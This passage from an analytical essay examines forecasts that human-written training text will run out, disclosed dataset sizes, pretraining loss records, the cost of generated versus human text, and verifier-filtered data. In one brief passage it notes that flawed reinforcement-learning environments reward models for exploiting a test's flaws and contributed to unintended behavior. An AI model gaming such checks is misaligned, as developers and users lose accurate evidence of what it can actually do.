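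A dataset's size can also overstate how much human text it contains. K2-Horizon's developers trained it on 22 trillion tokens, about 10 trillion of which they generated with models. Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are a better measure of demand for human text, because its developers tried to exclude all model-written text.

The table shows exhaustion dates recalculated from these disclosures, using Epoch AI's central estimate of a 300-trillion-token stock. Each row assumes that dataset size keeps growing at its yearly rate from 2024 to 2026. The middle rows also assume that Qwen3's dataset is still the largest in 2026.

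| Largest dataset in 2024 | Largest dataset in 2026 | Yearly growth | Text runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion (Epoch AI's trend) | 58 trillion (projected) | 2.4-fold | 2028 |
| 10 trillion (Epoch AI's trend) | 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 1.9-fold | 2029 |
| 16 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 1.5-fold | 2031 |
| 16 trillion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 30 trillion (MAI-Thinking-1) | 1.4-fold | 2033 |

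The disclosures therefore move the date one to five years later. Only the date in the last row falls outside Epoch AI's 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

### What closed laboratories may be using

These calculations leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not publish the size of their training datasets. Any of them could be far ahead of Alibaba and Microsoft.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often much less. 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article on Anthropic's disclosures.

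For a training run of 10^26 operations, the compute-optimal dataset is about 18 trillion tokens. To reach the projected 58 trillion, Anthropic would have had to train at ten times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. That is quite believable, since Meta trained Llama 3 70B at about 11 times the optimal ratio. Reaching Epoch AI's low estimate of the stock, 100 trillion tokens, would take 30 times the optimal ratio, and reaching its central estimate, 300 trillion, would take about 270 times. So these Claude models very probably didn't use as many tokens as the central estimate, but the compute limit alone cannot rule out that they used as many as the low one.

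In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han suggest that some developers may be much closer to the limit. They write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, because smaller models save compute in reinforcement learning and in use. At 10^26 operations, 100-fold overtraining would take about 180 trillion tokens. If a leading laboratory trains this way, human text is already much scarcer than the disclosed datasets suggest.

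McCandlish's limit is also far below the compute that Epoch AI expected. Epoch projected that the largest training run would use 5 × 10^28 operations in 2028. At fourfold growth a year, that implies about 3 × 10^27 for the largest run of 2026, which is thirty times the limit, though other companies may have trained larger models than Anthropic did.

According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains in ability. If he is right, this would undermine the forecast that human text will run out more than any error in counting web pages would. Epoch AI's dates depend on datasets continuing to grow, and if the compute in each run stops growing, developers will need more text only if they overtrain more heavily.

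### Scoring the dates

The 2022 forecast predicted the growth of datasets well but underestimated the supply of good text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, and their median dates for when the largest dataset would use it up were in early and mid-2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 after training it on 16 trillion tokens, or about 13 trillion words, so datasets had passed the estimated limit almost exactly on schedule. But developers didn't run out of good text, because they learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough. A year later, Alibaba used more than twice as much text as Meta had.

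The 2024 revision is harder to score. Its 80% range starts in 2026, so Villalobos and colleagues thought exhaustion by now was possible but unlikely. No developer has disclosed reaching the limit, as they would have expected, so this is weak evidence about whether 2028 is the right median. The disclosed datasets suggest 2028 is somewhat early, but one very large undisclosed dataset could reverse that conclusion. Their alternative date of 2025, for 100-fold overtraining, has passed without any disclosed dataset reaching the required size.

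### "Peak data"

Some of the best-known claims that human text is running out came from company leaders, who did not estimate how much of it exists. Sam Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI would run out of human text, but that the industry should be all right once models could write good synthetic data (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*).

Ilya Sutskever made a stronger claim at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024: "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more" (The Verge, reposted by Low (2024) in *OpenAI Cofounder Says 'Peak Data' Reached, AI Training 'As We Know It'*). He compared data to fossil fuel, which will eventually run out. According to Reuters, he led up to the remark about one internet by saying that compute is growing but "the data is not growing" (Dastin (2024), *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever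 says*).

Sutskever was roughly right that the supply is not growing, as the steady size of Google's index suggests. But peak oil normally means the year when the world extracts the most oil, and by that standard data had not peaked, because the largest disclosed dataset more than doubled in the year after Llama 3.1. Unlike burning fuel, training also doesn't use up the text. A developer can train on the same page again, filter it better or have a model rewrite it.

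Sutskever's other prediction, that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," had no date. It has partly come true if it means that developers will rely less on collected human text, since K2-Horizon's developers generated nearly half of their training tokens. Pretraining has not stopped being worth the money, though, if that is what he meant. The full talk has proved more accurate than that one line, because Sutskever also said that existing data could take AI further and that models might generate new data.

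Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, went further in an interview on 8 January 2025. Rogelberg transcribes him as saying that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this "happened basically last year." Nairametrics (2025) quotes a longer passage, in which Musk said that AI had "run out of the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos." He said the only way to add to this was with synthetic data.

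Taken literally, Musk's claim that human knowledge ran out in 2024 was wrong by a wide margin. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens, of which a filter as strict as FineWeb's would keep about 76 trillion. Llama 3.1's dataset, from the same year, was about a fifth of that filtered total. Private messages and closed platforms hold several times more text. A weaker claim, that by 2024 the leading companies had already collected most of the good text that was easy to get, may well be true. Rogelberg describes Epoch AI's projection as only slightly more conservative than Musk's claim, but its median date is four years later.

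### Pretraining kept improving

In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals contradicted Sutskever's view of scaling with the claim "No walls in sight!", but he was describing Google's own product and gave no measurements. A year later, two of Google's competitors published much better evidence.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure in safety agreements. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share this kind of data.

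Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to the last one, and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of this value over all tokens in the test text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 0.91 means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, while a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

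The table gives some of the published values. The early OpenAI figures come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the rest from 机器之心. The two companies used different test texts, so only models from the same company can be compared.

| Company | Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 2023 | about 0.91 |
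| OpenAI | o3 | 2025 | 0.902 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 |
| OpenAI | Unreleased model | Nov 2026 | 0.732 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 0.279 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased model | Nov 2026 | 0.225 |

Researchers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The multiple ranges from about four to ten depending on how they draw the lines, according to a Swedish news article, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The researchers also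 thought that Anthropic's loss had fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years while OpenAI's stayed fairly flat.

This is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining would stall in the mid-2020s for lack of text. It is weaker evidence about the supply of text, since loss can also fall because of better algorithms, larger models, better filtering or generated data. Neither company's record shows how much of the improvement came from generated data. According to 机器之心, Kaplan listed synthetic data among the things that still require a lot of compute, which confirms only that Anthropic makes it. Models with equal loss can also differ widely in what they can do.

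OpenAI's flat years don't look like the data wall that Sutskever described, because a general shortage of human text should have slowed Anthropic too. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. But Anthropic could draw on the same public web, and its loss fell by about 11% between early 2023 and early 2025.

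In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in about March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. This would have let OpenAI apply two years of accumulated research at once and use computing power it could not exploit before. gw does not claim certainty, but thinks this should be the default explanation until someone finds evidence against it. The explanation fits the timing of the break well. If it is right, neither the flat period nor the sudden fall has much to do with the supply of text.

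The record has some technical weaknesses too. OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code, which it admits is a small sample. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the early scores may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, which would change the average loss per token. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Testing on code also limits what the record can show about human writing, because developers can generate and test code in bulk. A model could therefore improve greatly at predicting code while improving much less at predicting novels or letters.

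Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute instead of dates. That plot would also help show whether OpenAI needed more text. If loss fell mainly because the company used more compute, it probably needed more tokens too. If loss fell at constant compute, OpenAI was getting more out of roughly the same amount of training.

### Better text instead of more text

Patel and Han tried to measure how much better data has improved pretraining. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a model and a public dataset from that year. They then trained small models using methods and data from different years, such as a 2019 method with 2025 data. They couldn't fairly compare the models by loss because the training data varied, so they used the average score on ten relatively easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

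At 10^19 operations, training on the 2025 data instead of the 2019 data let a model reach the same score with a twelfth of the compute. Better model designs and training methods gave a 3.7-fold gain in compute efficiency. The two improvements were mostly independent, so better data helped old designs about as much as new ones. Spread evenly over six years, the 12-fold gain from data comes to about 1.5-fold a year.

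The result matters for exhaustion because most of that gain probably came from higher-quality text. A compute-optimal run of 10^19 operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, already held about 9 billion. Its developers had collected pages that Reddit users had linked to and liked. By 2025, developers were choosing from scrapes of the whole web, and some trained a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. Villalobos and colleagues had expected only modest gains from more careful selection, which was much too pessimistic at this scale.

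Patel and Han doubt that frontier models would show the same gain. A small model has little capacity, so its developer has to choose its training data carefully, but a large model may learn something even from poor pages. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer may have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works worse than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

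They also warn against concluding that data mattered more than models overall. Much of the research on model design made larger training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and an experiment with small models hardly measures that benefit.

Patel and Han's result leaves open whether generated data can expand the supply. If better data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, and people are not producing another internet's worth of text, developers can improve a fixed collection only so far, and further progress would have to come from generated data. Patel and Han say that laboratories obviously use generated data widely. They did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without making models worse, but they have no particular reason to think it will fail. They also mention researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could speed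 up work on data by trying many datasets and seeing which produced the best models.

The rewriting experiments described earlier partly answer the question, since rewritten pages clearly helped at small and medium scale. But those gains came from using human pages more efficiently, so they do not show that a developer could keep improving its models for years with no new human text.

### Changes in the supply

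Epoch AI's estimate treats the stock of public text as fixed, but website owners have been closing parts of it to AI developers. In July 2024, the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, published a study of 14,000 web domains used in training datasets. Rogelberg reports that owners were restricting the sources of some of these datasets by as much as 45%.

If restrictions on this scale removed 45% of the effective stock, developers would have 165 trillion tokens instead of 300 trillion and would run out only about eight months sooner. They would also still have the copies they downloaded before the restrictions. The greater harm may be to quality, if the owners who block crawlers tend to have the best text, and to newer companies that have no old copies.

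AI-written pages affect the supply differently, by lowering the share of human text in new crawls of the web. Suppose that a tenth of web pages disappear each year, and that models write half of the pages that replace them. After four years, models would have written about 17% of the web. A developer who collected 20 trillion tokens from it as human text would accidentally include more than 3 trillion generated tokens. These numbers are invented, but the disappearance rate is within the range that Villalobos and colleagues found for broken links. A developer with an older archive would still have the human pages that disappeared, so the stock of human text would not shrink for everyone.

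Developers have also looked for human language outside the indexed web. Some have signed deals with publishers. According to Rogelberg, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had employees transcribe podcasts and YouTube videos. But at 150 words a minute, it takes about 90 million hours of speech to produce a trillion tokens.

Books are another source of text. Anthropic bought millions of printed books, and contractors cut off the bindings and scanned the pages, according to a June 2025 ruling by the American judge William Alsup. This is further evidence against Musk's claim that AI had already used all books ever written, since a company had little reason to scan books whose text it could easily get elsewhere. But even a huge purchase adds little to the total. If a book holds 100,000 tokens, ten million books hold 1 trillion, or the equivalent of 3 trillion when a developer trains on them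 three times. That is 1% of the effective stock, enough to postpone exhaustion by about four days if training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year. A developer would buy this many books for the quality of the writing or a safer legal position, not to keep pace with that growth.

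## Is generated text cheaper than human text?

Generated text usually costs thousands of times less than new human writing, but more than web pages a developer already has. Whether cost makes the crossover come sooner therefore depends on which human text the generated data would replace and how much extra compute it takes to generate.

### The compute formula

Tramel adds the compute for generation to the usual formula for training:

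C = 6 × P_train × D_train + 2 × P_gen × D_gen

P_train is the number of parameters in the new model, and D_train is the number of tokens it trains on. P_gen is the number of parameters in the generator, and D_gen is the number of tokens it writes. For mixture-of-experts models, P_train and P_gen include only the parameters active for each token.

In Tramel's example, a generator with 12 billion parameters writes 1.9 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.6 × 10^22 operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens takes about 3.0 × 10^23, so generation adds about 15% to the training compute.

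Dividing the second term by the first gives the added cost for any run:

generation ÷ training = 1/3 × (P_gen ÷ P_train) × (D_gen ÷ D_train)

A generator much smaller than the new model therefore adds very little computation. The table applies this to a hypothetical frontier model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, half of them generated. Training the model takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations.

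| Generator's active parameters | Added compute if the developer keeps every output | Added compute if the developer keeps one output in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.5% | 5% |
| 12 billion | 2% | 20% |
| 100 billion | 17% | 167% |

Discarding nine of every ten outputs multiplies the cost of generation by ten, because the generator has to write 150 trillion tokens to supply 15 trillion. This is still affordable with a small generator, but if the generator is as large as the new model, generating the text takes more compute than training the new model on it.

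Reusing generated text lowers its cost per use. Phi-4's developers paid once for text that they trained on many times, and K2-Horizon's developers could spread the cost of one dataset over four models.

### Generation takes more chip time than the formula suggests

Tramel's formula counts only the tokens that the generator writes. A generator that rephrases a page must also read it, which roughly doubles the operations if the original and the new version are the same length.

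Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at training. In training, a chip can process all the tokens of a document at once, but a generator produces them one at a time and must fetch its parameters from memory at each step. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model generated the FinePhrase dataset at about 9,200 tokens per second on each Nvidia H100 chip. That is about 31 trillion operations per second, or 3% of the chip's peak speed. The developers of SYNTH reached about 30% when training their 600-million-parameter model. At those rates, an operation takes ten times as long in generation as in training, and the 3-billion-parameter generator in the table would add about 5% to chip time instead of 0.5%. A frontier laboratory could probably run its generators more efficiently.

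Generating a small model's training data can take more compute than training the model. According to *It's All Training*, producing the final SYNTH dataset took about 6,100 chip-hours, roughly seven times as many as training the 600-million-parameter model on it. The total excludes more than 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote examples for training the generators.

Generating text takes a smaller share of chip-hours as the model being trained grows. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, generators of about 1 billion parameters took 26.7% of all chip-hours for a 400-million-parameter model and 19.2% for a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Frontier models are about a hundred times larger than the second model, so a 1-billion-parameter generator would add very little to the chip-hours they need.

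### The price of a billion generated tokens

Tramel has estimated the cost of generating text on successive generations of Nvidia chips. The table compares these estimates with prices for two datasets, calculated from the chip-hours in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* and Tramel's rental price of $2.50–3.00 an hour. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the more expensive dataset, REWIRE, by rewriting web pages.

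| Generator | Chip | Cost per billion tokens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | H100 | $46–87 | Tramel's estimate |
| 3 billion | H100 | $14–35 | Tramel's estimate |
| 3 billion | B200 (2026) | $0.75–3.70 | Tramel's estimate |
| 3 billion | Next generation (2028) | $0.08–0.40 | Tramel's estimate |
| 1.7 billion (FinePhrase) | H100 | $76–91 | Reported chip-hours |
| 70 billion (REWIRE) | H100 | $2,200–2,640 | Reported chip-hours |

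Tramel's estimates look optimistic. FinePhrase cost two to six times as much as Tramel estimated for the same chip, even though it used a smaller generator. Tramel's later estimates also assume that each new chip runs about ten times as fast for the same rent.

If chips improve that much, generated text will become cheaper relative to human labour, but not necessarily relative to training. Faster chips speed up both generation and training, so the percentages in the first table would stay the same. Tramel jokes about pushing 5 trillion tokens through a prompt 100 times for less than $100,000. That is plausible at the estimated 2028 prices, but the developer would have 500 trillion tokens to train on, many of them repetitive.

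### The price of new human text

In an extreme example from Villalobos and colleagues, 10 million people paid to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year and earn hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 88 trillion tokens. If wages came to $300 billion, or $30,000 a person, a billion tokens would cost about $3.4 million, around 40,000 times FinePhrase's cost per billion tokens.

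Even this cost estimate is too low, because it assumes that people type without pausing to think and never take a day off. A writer who produced 2,000 words a day for 250 days a year would write a fourteenth as much as one of these typists. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, about half the output of the example's 10 million typists.

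Licensing existing text usually costs less than commissioning it, though prices vary enormously. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. Tramel estimates the supply of such forum text at 1–2 trillion tokens, which would make the price $30,000–60,000 per billion tokens for each year of access. Books cost far more. In November 2024, HarperCollins was offering some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence and keeping another $2,500 itself, which comes to $50 million per billion tokens at 100,000 tokens a book.

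Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors comes to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, or $30 million per billion tokens at 100,000 tokens per book. The payment settled claims that Anthropic had downloaded pirated copies, so it is not a market price for training text. Judge Alsup had already ruled that training on books was fair use. The sum also reflected the risk of losing at trial, since American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully copies. The settlement did not include a licence for future training. If a company bought and scanned printed books for a hypothetical $20 each, it would pay $200,000 per billion tokens, or 1/150 of the settlement rate.

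The supply of licensed text is also limited. Tramel estimates that publishers of news, books and academic work could supply only 0.1–1 trillion tokens. Adding the forum text brings the total to at most 3 trillion, a fifth of the generated tokens that make up half of the hypothetical frontier run.

### Web text is almost free, but training on it is not

Developers do not have to commission or license most of their human text. Common Crawl's archive is free, and a developer who has already downloaded and filtered a copy can reuse it for almost nothing, so generating new text costs more than using those pages.

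But a developer also has to pay for training on the text. In the hypothetical frontier run, training on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^20 operations. On H100 chips running at 30% of peak speed, that costs about $1,400–1,700 at Tramel's rental prices, whether a person or a model wrote the text. Generated text at FinePhrase's price adds about 5% to this, so it is worth buying if each token is at least 5% more useful than a token of free web text. Text at REWIRE's price would have to be about 2.6 times as useful.

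Training a new model with 8 billion parameters costs only $110–135 per billion tokens, so text at FinePhrase's price would have to be about two-thirds more useful than web text to justify its cost. Developers with the largest models therefore have the most to gain from paying for better text, even though they have the most free text to choose from.

### Are the cheap tokens useful?

*BeyondWeb* provides the most favourable evidence. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the same average accuracy after 23.2 billion tokens of DatologyAI's data as after 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, the lightly filtered web dataset. Tramel used these results to calculate the total compute, including generation:

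| Training data | Generation (operations) | Training (operations) | Total compared with web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0 | 8.64 × 10^21 | 100% |
| BeyondWeb, 8-billion-parameter generator | 3.71 × 10^20 | 1.11 × 10^21 | 17% |
| BeyondWeb, 3-billion-parameter generator | 1.39 × 10^20 | 1.11 × 10^21 | 14% |

Generated text would still take less chip time than web text under less favorable assumptions. If the generators also read as many tokens as they wrote, the totals would rise to 21% and 16% of the chip time for web text. If each generation operation took ten times as much chip time as a training operation, the original totals would rise to about 56% and 29%.

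The choice of baseline matters more, because a developer could get some of the same saving by selecting better pages, without rewriting any. Models trained on DatologyAI's data matched the accuracy of models trained on RedPajama 7.7 times faster, but of those trained on Nvidia's best synthetic web data only 2.7 times faster.

Another DatologyAI experiment shows that generated text can improve a model's accuracy only slightly. The researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each. Training on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice gave an average accuracy of 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with model-written continuations of the web pages raised this to 46.2%, while *BeyondWeb* data reached 50.4%. Continuing a page takes about as much compute as generating any other text of the same length with the same model, but the continuations brought only a seventh of the gain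 from *BeyondWeb* data.

The same problem affects rephrasing. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* tested eight rewriting prompts from earlier work, and only one produced better results than the DCLM web dataset. Training with REWIRE scored slightly lower than DCLM (13.5 versus 13.8), despite its much higher generation cost. The best FinePhrase format scored 17.2. Generators with 12 or 27 billion parameters took five to ten times as much chip time as small ones, with no clear benefit.

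A low price per token is therefore a poor guide to value. A developer who chooses the wrong prompt pays to generate text that is worse than free web pages, and then pays much more to train on it.

### Preference data, where people are the alternative

The comparison is different in post-training, where developers often pay people to write or judge answers. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and generated preference data, which consists of pairs of answers labelled to show which is better, on equal budgets. They estimated that a human-labelled example costs about $1.30, based on payments to crowdworkers in an earlier project. A generated example cost about 1 cent for conversations in which a model should be helpful, and 2 cents for summaries. A budget of $1,000 therefore bought 769 human examples or roughly 98,000 generated conversations.

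The study fine-tuned three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Generated data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, and most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. After that, the results levelled off or got worse, probably because every example came from the same small generator. Human data kept improving the models. At $13,000 it overtook the best result from generated data on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summaries. Mixing the two sources did not combine their strengths.

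Banerjee and colleagues used a model to judge the results, and it might have favoured a model's style of writing, though it agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. The experiment is also weak evidence about tasks that need expertise. A laboratory with billions of dollars can afford $13,000, so it would choose human examples wherever they lead to a better model. Low cost makes generated examples more likely to outnumber human ones in this kind of data, but a developer may still spend most of its money on the human examples.

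### Does cost favour an early crossover?

Rephrasing web pages already costs too little to delay the crossover at frontier scale. At FinePhrase's price, a small model could write half of a 30-trillion-token dataset for about $1.1–1.4 million, while training on the whole dataset would cost $42–51 million. How much rephrased text developers use will depend mainly on how large a share of the dataset it can make up before it stops improving the model.

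Cost is a more serious obstacle for data that needs a large generator and heavy filtering, such as difficult reasoning problems. If a developer discards most of the output, generation can cost more than training, so the examples it keeps have to be much more useful than ordinary text. Reinforcement learning adds the cost of generating new rollouts during training.

Cost gives developers little reason to replace good web pages they have not yet used, but generated text more easily improves on repeated pages. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, models had only a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of human text. Adding generated versions of that text was worth 3.4–5.2 times as many unique tokens as repetition alone. For a developer that short of text, spending a fifth or a quarter of its chip-hours on generation would be worthwhile. Cost therefore favours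 an early crossover to generated text in specialised subjects where human text is scarce, and a later one in general web text.

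## Does generated data work only where answers can be checked?

Heavily filtered data takes a lot of compute per token, but it can be better than its generator's usual output. Filtering works best where a verifier can check answers with little compute, as in mathematics and programming, and reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of checking. This is why some forecasters, including Epoch AI in *AI in 2030*, expect models to generate much of their own training data through reinforcement learning, even if pretraining still uses human text. By some measures, data generated this way may already account for more than half of frontier training.

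### How checking turns attempts into data

A developer can make a model better at repairing programs by having it write several repairs for each of many broken programs, then testing every repair. The repairs that pass can become fine-tuning data, or the test results can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The improved model succeeds more often, so the developer can repeat the process with harder programs.

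The filtered data is better than the model's average output because checking a repair is much easier than writing one. If 20% of the model's attempts are right, 1,000 attempts contain 200 right answers and 800 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would keep 190 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. The training data would then be 83% right, about four times the model's own rate.

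In general, if a fraction p of attempts are right, and the verifier accepts a fraction a of right answers and b of wrong ones, the accuracy of the kept data is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table applies this to easier and harder problems, with a at 95%.

| Attempts that are right | Wrong answers accepted | Kept from 1,000 attempts | Accuracy of kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 230 | 83% |
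| 1% | 5% | 59 | 16% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 10 | 95% |

A verifier that is good enough for easy problems can be nearly useless for hard ones, because wrong answers are much more common. Proof checkers are appealing largely because they almost never accept a wrong proof. But no verifier helps with a problem the model never solves.

Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the developer compares each score with the group's average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update makes the passes more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model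 solves only some of the time.

The two uses also add different amounts to the generated share. Fine-tuning would use only the two attempts that passed, while reinforcement learning trains on all eight.

### What developers have made

In geometry, a computer program can write the problems as well as check the answers. *Seed-Prover* (2025), a report from the Chinese company ByteDance, describes a system that generated more than 230 million geometry problems. Such a system builds a diagram and deduces facts about it, so every problem comes with a proof.

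Programming tasks usually start from human work. For its M2.1 model, the Chinese company MiniMax built more than 100,000 programming environments from real GitHub repositories. An environment combines one or more tasks with the software needed to attempt them and check the results. Anthropic has thousands of environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), though each can contain many tasks. The company also has evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents of unintended behavior by its models. A faulty test does more damage than a faulty web page because reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting the test's flaws.

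If a model attempts each of 100,000 tasks eight times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces only 16 billion tokens, about 0.05% of a 30-trillion-token pretraining run. Matching that run would take far more tasks, far longer attempts or nearly 1,900 passes over the same tasks. Longer attempts are the most likely route, since an AI agent working for hours can produce millions of tokens.

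Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and by 2024 at the latest, models were writing most of the fine-tuning data for open models. In 2023 employees of the software company Databricks wrote the 15,000 examples in Dolly by hand, while researchers at Stanford made the 52,000 examples in Alpaca by giving an OpenAI model 175 human-written tasks to imitate. In June 2024 Nvidia reported that over 98% of the post-training data for Nemotron-4 340B, then one of the largest open models, was synthetic. Tülu 3, released that November by the Allen Institute for AI, used about 940,000 prompts for fine-tuning, and its developers generated 43% of their prompts with models. In OpenThoughts3, a 2025 dataset of 1.2 million reasoning examples, a model wrote every answer.

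### When checking is unnecessary

OpenThoughts3 is also good evidence that generated data can work without a verifier. Its developers tried several ways to filter out bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping everything. K2-Horizon's developers left most of their generated solutions unchecked too. In both cases a capable model generated training data for a model that had not yet learned the skill, so even the unfiltered data was better than what the model being trained could produce.

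*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an essay on training data, describes how leading laboratories train large models that are too expensive to offer to customers, then use them to write data for smaller ones. The essay also gives an example of grounding, which means giving the model a source document. When the author asked Claude for stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a different encyclopedia article each time adds variety and supplies the facts.

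Neither method can take the best existing model far beyond its own level. A laboratory with the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, and a source document contains only what its author knew. Checking answers can select the model's rare successes on problems it usually fails, for use in training. So generated data works well without a verifier for developers who are catching up, but those at the frontier need one much more.

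### How much post-training can add

Models with almost equal pretraining loss can have very different abilities. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives the figures reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

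| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. That is a large gain, since only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale. GPT-4.5, which had much better pretraining but no comparable training in reasoning, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect of the same kind. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

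Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, but other factors probably contributed. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, so they also use more compute on each question. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) suggests that o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1, a slightly better base model than GPT-4o. The capability scores also came from different evaluation set-ups, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

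Pachocki argues that other training methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains in pretraining. This is nearly the opposite view of where ability comes from, but the two views are compatible. A model may need good pretraining before reinforcement learning can do much for it, and two models with the same pretraining may still end up with very different abilities.

Labs seem to have scaled up this kind of training at different times. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from GPT-4.5. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out that the capability scores of OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and suspects that both changes reflect large-scale reinforcement learning. If so,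 the crossover through reinforcement learning may also come a year or more apart at different companies. The share does not have to keep rising, either. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, which gives developers a good reason to put more compute back into pretraining.

### Reinforcement learning's share of compute

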